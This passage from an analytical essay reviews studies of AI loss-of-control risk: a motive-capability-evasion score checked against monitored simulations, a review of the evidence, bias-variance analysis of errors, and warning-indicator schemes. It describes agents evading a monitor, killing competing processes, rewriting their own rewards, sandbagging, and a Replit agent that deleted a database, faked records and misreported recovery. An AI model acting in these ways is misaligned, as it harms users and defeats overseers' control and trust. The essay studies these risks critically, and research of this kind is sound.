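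- Misaligned motive covers curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety).
- Harm-enabling capability covers autonomy, skill at cyberattacks, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.
- Monitoring evasion covers situational awareness, sandbagging (hiding one's abilities), deception, persuasion and sabotage.

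Each factor gets a score between 0 and 1, which is the average of its aspects. The overall score is

loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion.

Huang and colleagues multiply the three factors because they think the risk comes from having all three together. A model that scored 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4 would get 0.112 overall. If its evasion score fell to 0.1, its overall score would fall to 0.028.

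They then tested the models on 400 simulated cases, 20 variations on each of 20 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent runs short of memory and can free some by killing a competing program. A case counted as a failure only if the agent took the harmful action and got past a monitor running on GPT-4.1. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84. The correlation between a model's score for a particular scenario and its failure rate in that scenario was 0.57. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores account for about 71% of the variation in failure rates between models, but only about 32% of the variation between individual pairs of model and scenario.

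With only thirteen models, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, using a standard approximation. That interval is probably too narrow, because the approximation treats the models as independent and five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

The larger problem is that the short tests and the scenarios share a design. Huang and colleagues built every scenario by combining one aspect from each factor, so the scenarios call for the same behaviour that the tests measure. For example, the tests measure whether a model can give a monitor a convincing false explanation, and a model can fail many of the scenarios only by deceiving a monitor. The correlation shows that performance carries over from the short tests to the longer simulated scenarios, but it doesn't show that either predicts what happens outside the simulations.

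Some scenarios also gave the agent its harmful aim. In one, the agent had to analyse malware and then destroy it, but its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) also told it to hide a copy first. The agent listed hiding the copy as one of its tasks. This behaviour is dangerous, but the agent was following a harmful instruction, so it isn't a sign that training gave the model an aim of its own. If the shorter tasks also partly measure obedience, that could explain some of the correlation.

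Shared design probably doesn't explain the whole correlation. A model could have done badly on short questions about power-seeking and still behaved well in a long task, and the correlation was positive in all four groups of scenarios, ranging from 0.51 to 0.64. But it is unclear how much of the 0.84 correlation would remain if another team wrote the scenarios without seeing the 13 aspects. A stronger test would score models before release and compare those scores with how often the models caused real incidents.

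Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-27B on examples meant to reduce its three most pronounced motives, which were self-preservation, favouring AI and sycophancy. Its failure rate in the simulations fell from 32% to 25%, and then to 22% when they also told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect from the model. The drop to 25% is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation because it followed a change to a supposed cause. Nobody has shown that reducing a model's factual hallucinations would have the same effect.

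### How good the laboratory evidence is

Uuk and colleagues rated the quality of existing studies instead of testing models. Three of them independently judged 19 studies on whether each test measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property and gave results that would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote. Some studies concerned several properties, so this produced 25 assessments.

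A study rated insufficient in any of these respects counted as "speculative". Any other study counted as weak evidence if most of its ratings were cautionary, and as strong evidence if most were reasonable. The table shows the results and the judgements that stricter and more generous raters might have reached.

| Property | Assessments for and against | Judgement | Range from strict to generous |
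| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency | 3 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
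| Self-preservation | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

Their overall judgement that loss of control is "weakly plausible" is a rating of the evidence, not an estimate of how likely loss of control is. It means that studies have found signs of most of the relevant properties, but those studies have serious weaknesses. The most common weakness was artificial conditions. None of the 25 assessments included a "reasonable" rating for how well a study's results would hold in real use.

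The evidence may always be weak for the most dangerous properties. Nobody could responsibly let a model copy itself across the internet to see if it would succeed, for example. Uuk and colleagues point out that this may limit how strong the evidence can get, so a weak rating could reflect what researchers can safely test more than what the systems can do.

They chose the studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking results. They also count some studies more than once. Both studies behind the judgement on self-preservation, for example, are among the six that support the judgement on strategic deception. If their scenarios were misleading, both judgements would be weaker.

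The review's other main limit is that it covers systems only up to mid-2025. Its verdict on situational awareness already looks doubtful. Huang and colleagues tested whether mostly newer models could tell if they were in training or in use and find monitoring programs among other files, and the average score was 0.71. These tests differ from the older ones, so the scores don't show how much models improved. The incidents of July 2026 also provide some of the real-world evidence that the review lacked, although most of them happened during evaluations.

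One of the rated experiments comes close to testing whether small failures lead to larger ones. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks, each easier to cheat at than the last. As Uuk and colleagues describe it, some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward function without being trained to. They did so in fewer than 1% of cases, but further training against cheating didn't eliminate the behavior. This supports the idea that learning to cheat in small ways can lead to cheating in larger ones. A similar experiment could train models to bluff on factual questions and then check whether they became more likely to tamper with their rewards.

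### Systematic or scattered errors

Huang and Uuk's teams both look for signs of a system that works against people. Hägele and colleagues ask whether the errors of more capable models are systematic enough to fit that picture. They write a model's error as the sum of a recurring part and a scattered part,

error = bias² + variance,

and expect failures that come mostly from variance to look like industrial accidents.

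The paper builds on the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently and are harder to describe as pursuing a single goal. Hägele and colleagues built an artificial environment to check their findings, and in it variance came to dominate as models grew larger. This result and the larger share of variance on longer runs suggest that future failures may look more like accidents than revolts.

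If so, Heinrich's critics would have less reason to object to treating hallucinations as a warning. A confused agent that damages a power grid could be making the same kind of mistake as one that deletes a database, but with more at stake.

However, low consistency doesn't rule out a deliberate violation. An agent might delete the live database in 10% of runs and clear the right one in the rest. If each wrong deletion counts as 1 and each right one as 0, the average is 0.1, so the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. Variance therefore makes up 90% of the error, whether the agent is confused or knowingly breaks a rule whenever it sees a chance. If it deleted the live database in 90% of runs, the share would fall to 10%. At least in this simple case, the measure reflects how often the agent fails and not why, so rare but deliberate violations, which are among the most worrying failures,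 would look like accidents.

### Why the lists leave out hallucination

Hallucination is not one of Huang's 13 aspects or Uuk's eight properties. It is also not among the seven warning indicators that the Institute for Security and Technology proposed in February 2026: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation, and "model and behaviour drift" (a gradual loss of alignment while a system is in use).

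Uuk's team made the omission deliberately, to limit their scope. Huang's team similarly describes loss of control as going "beyond ordinary technical failures or misuse" and cites a survey of hallucination as an example of the literature on such problems. Their formula reflects this distinction by giving any agent with a motive score of zero an overall score of zero, however capable it is and however often it acts on false beliefs. The formula therefore can't represent the pure malfunctions that Stix and colleagues think could cause a loss of control.

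In one task, Huang's scoring even seems to penalize the safer behavior. The researchers recorded how often models asked for clarification of ambiguous requests, and counted asking as a sign of curiosity, which raises a model's score for misaligned motive. But an agent that is unsure which database its developer means should ask. A model that guessed instead would look safer on this task, although it would be more likely to delete the customer records.

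The Institute for Security and Technology's case is less clear, because hallucination appears in its report under other names. In the section on drift, the institute cites Kalai and colleagues' paper on why language models hallucinate, but that paper explains why hallucination persists after training, not why a model would become less aligned after release. Under deception, the institute includes rewards for "confident or persuasive but unknowingly misleading answers", but a model that misleads people unknowingly is not lying by Ren and colleagues' definition.

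According to the institute, the agent that deleted a production database on Replit then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could undo the deletion. The institute takes this as a sign of deception, self-preservation and scheming. The fake records look like an attempt to hide the damage, but the claim about recovery could have been an honest mistake, since the account doesn't establish what the agent believed.

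The level of alarm could depend on how the institute classifies such a case. Level 4 on its five-level scale lists several signs, including three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. It isn't clear whether one sign is enough. If it is, the deletion of the database would reach Level 4, higher than the Level 2 the institute later gave the attack on Hugging Face. If the agent was only mistaken, the deletion would be an isolated incident at Level 2 or lower.

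The omission probably comes partly from the Institute for Security and Technology's method. The institute borrowed it from intelligence agencies, which watch for signs of an attack, and quotes a military definition of an indicator as something that reflects an adversary's intention or capability. An agent that makes an honest mistake has no hostile intention to detect. Yet the institute also cites accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices as precedents for losing control of AI. Those accidents happened in complex systems with no adversary, so a list of indicators modelled on them would give more attention to false beliefs and misleading feedback. The omission therefore looks more like an oversight in the institute's case than in the other two.

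Leaving out hallucination in general is still reasonable. All language models hallucinate to some extent, so an indicator triggered by any invented fact, such as a made-up birthday, would always be on and would be useless as a warning. The overall hallucination rate would also be a poor indicator, because it can rise or fall with how often a model declines to answer.

Narrower measures could be more useful. One is how often agents take irreversible actions based on a false belief they could easily have checked. This would help estimate the risk of serious accidents, especially if it also recorded which safeguards remained. Another is how often agents claim to have done work that their own logs show they didn't do. An increase in such false reports would weaken oversight by people who rely on them, whatever the cause. If the increase occurred mainly when agents had the relevant log in view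 and expected a reward for success, it would also be evidence that training was teaching them to mislead their overseers.
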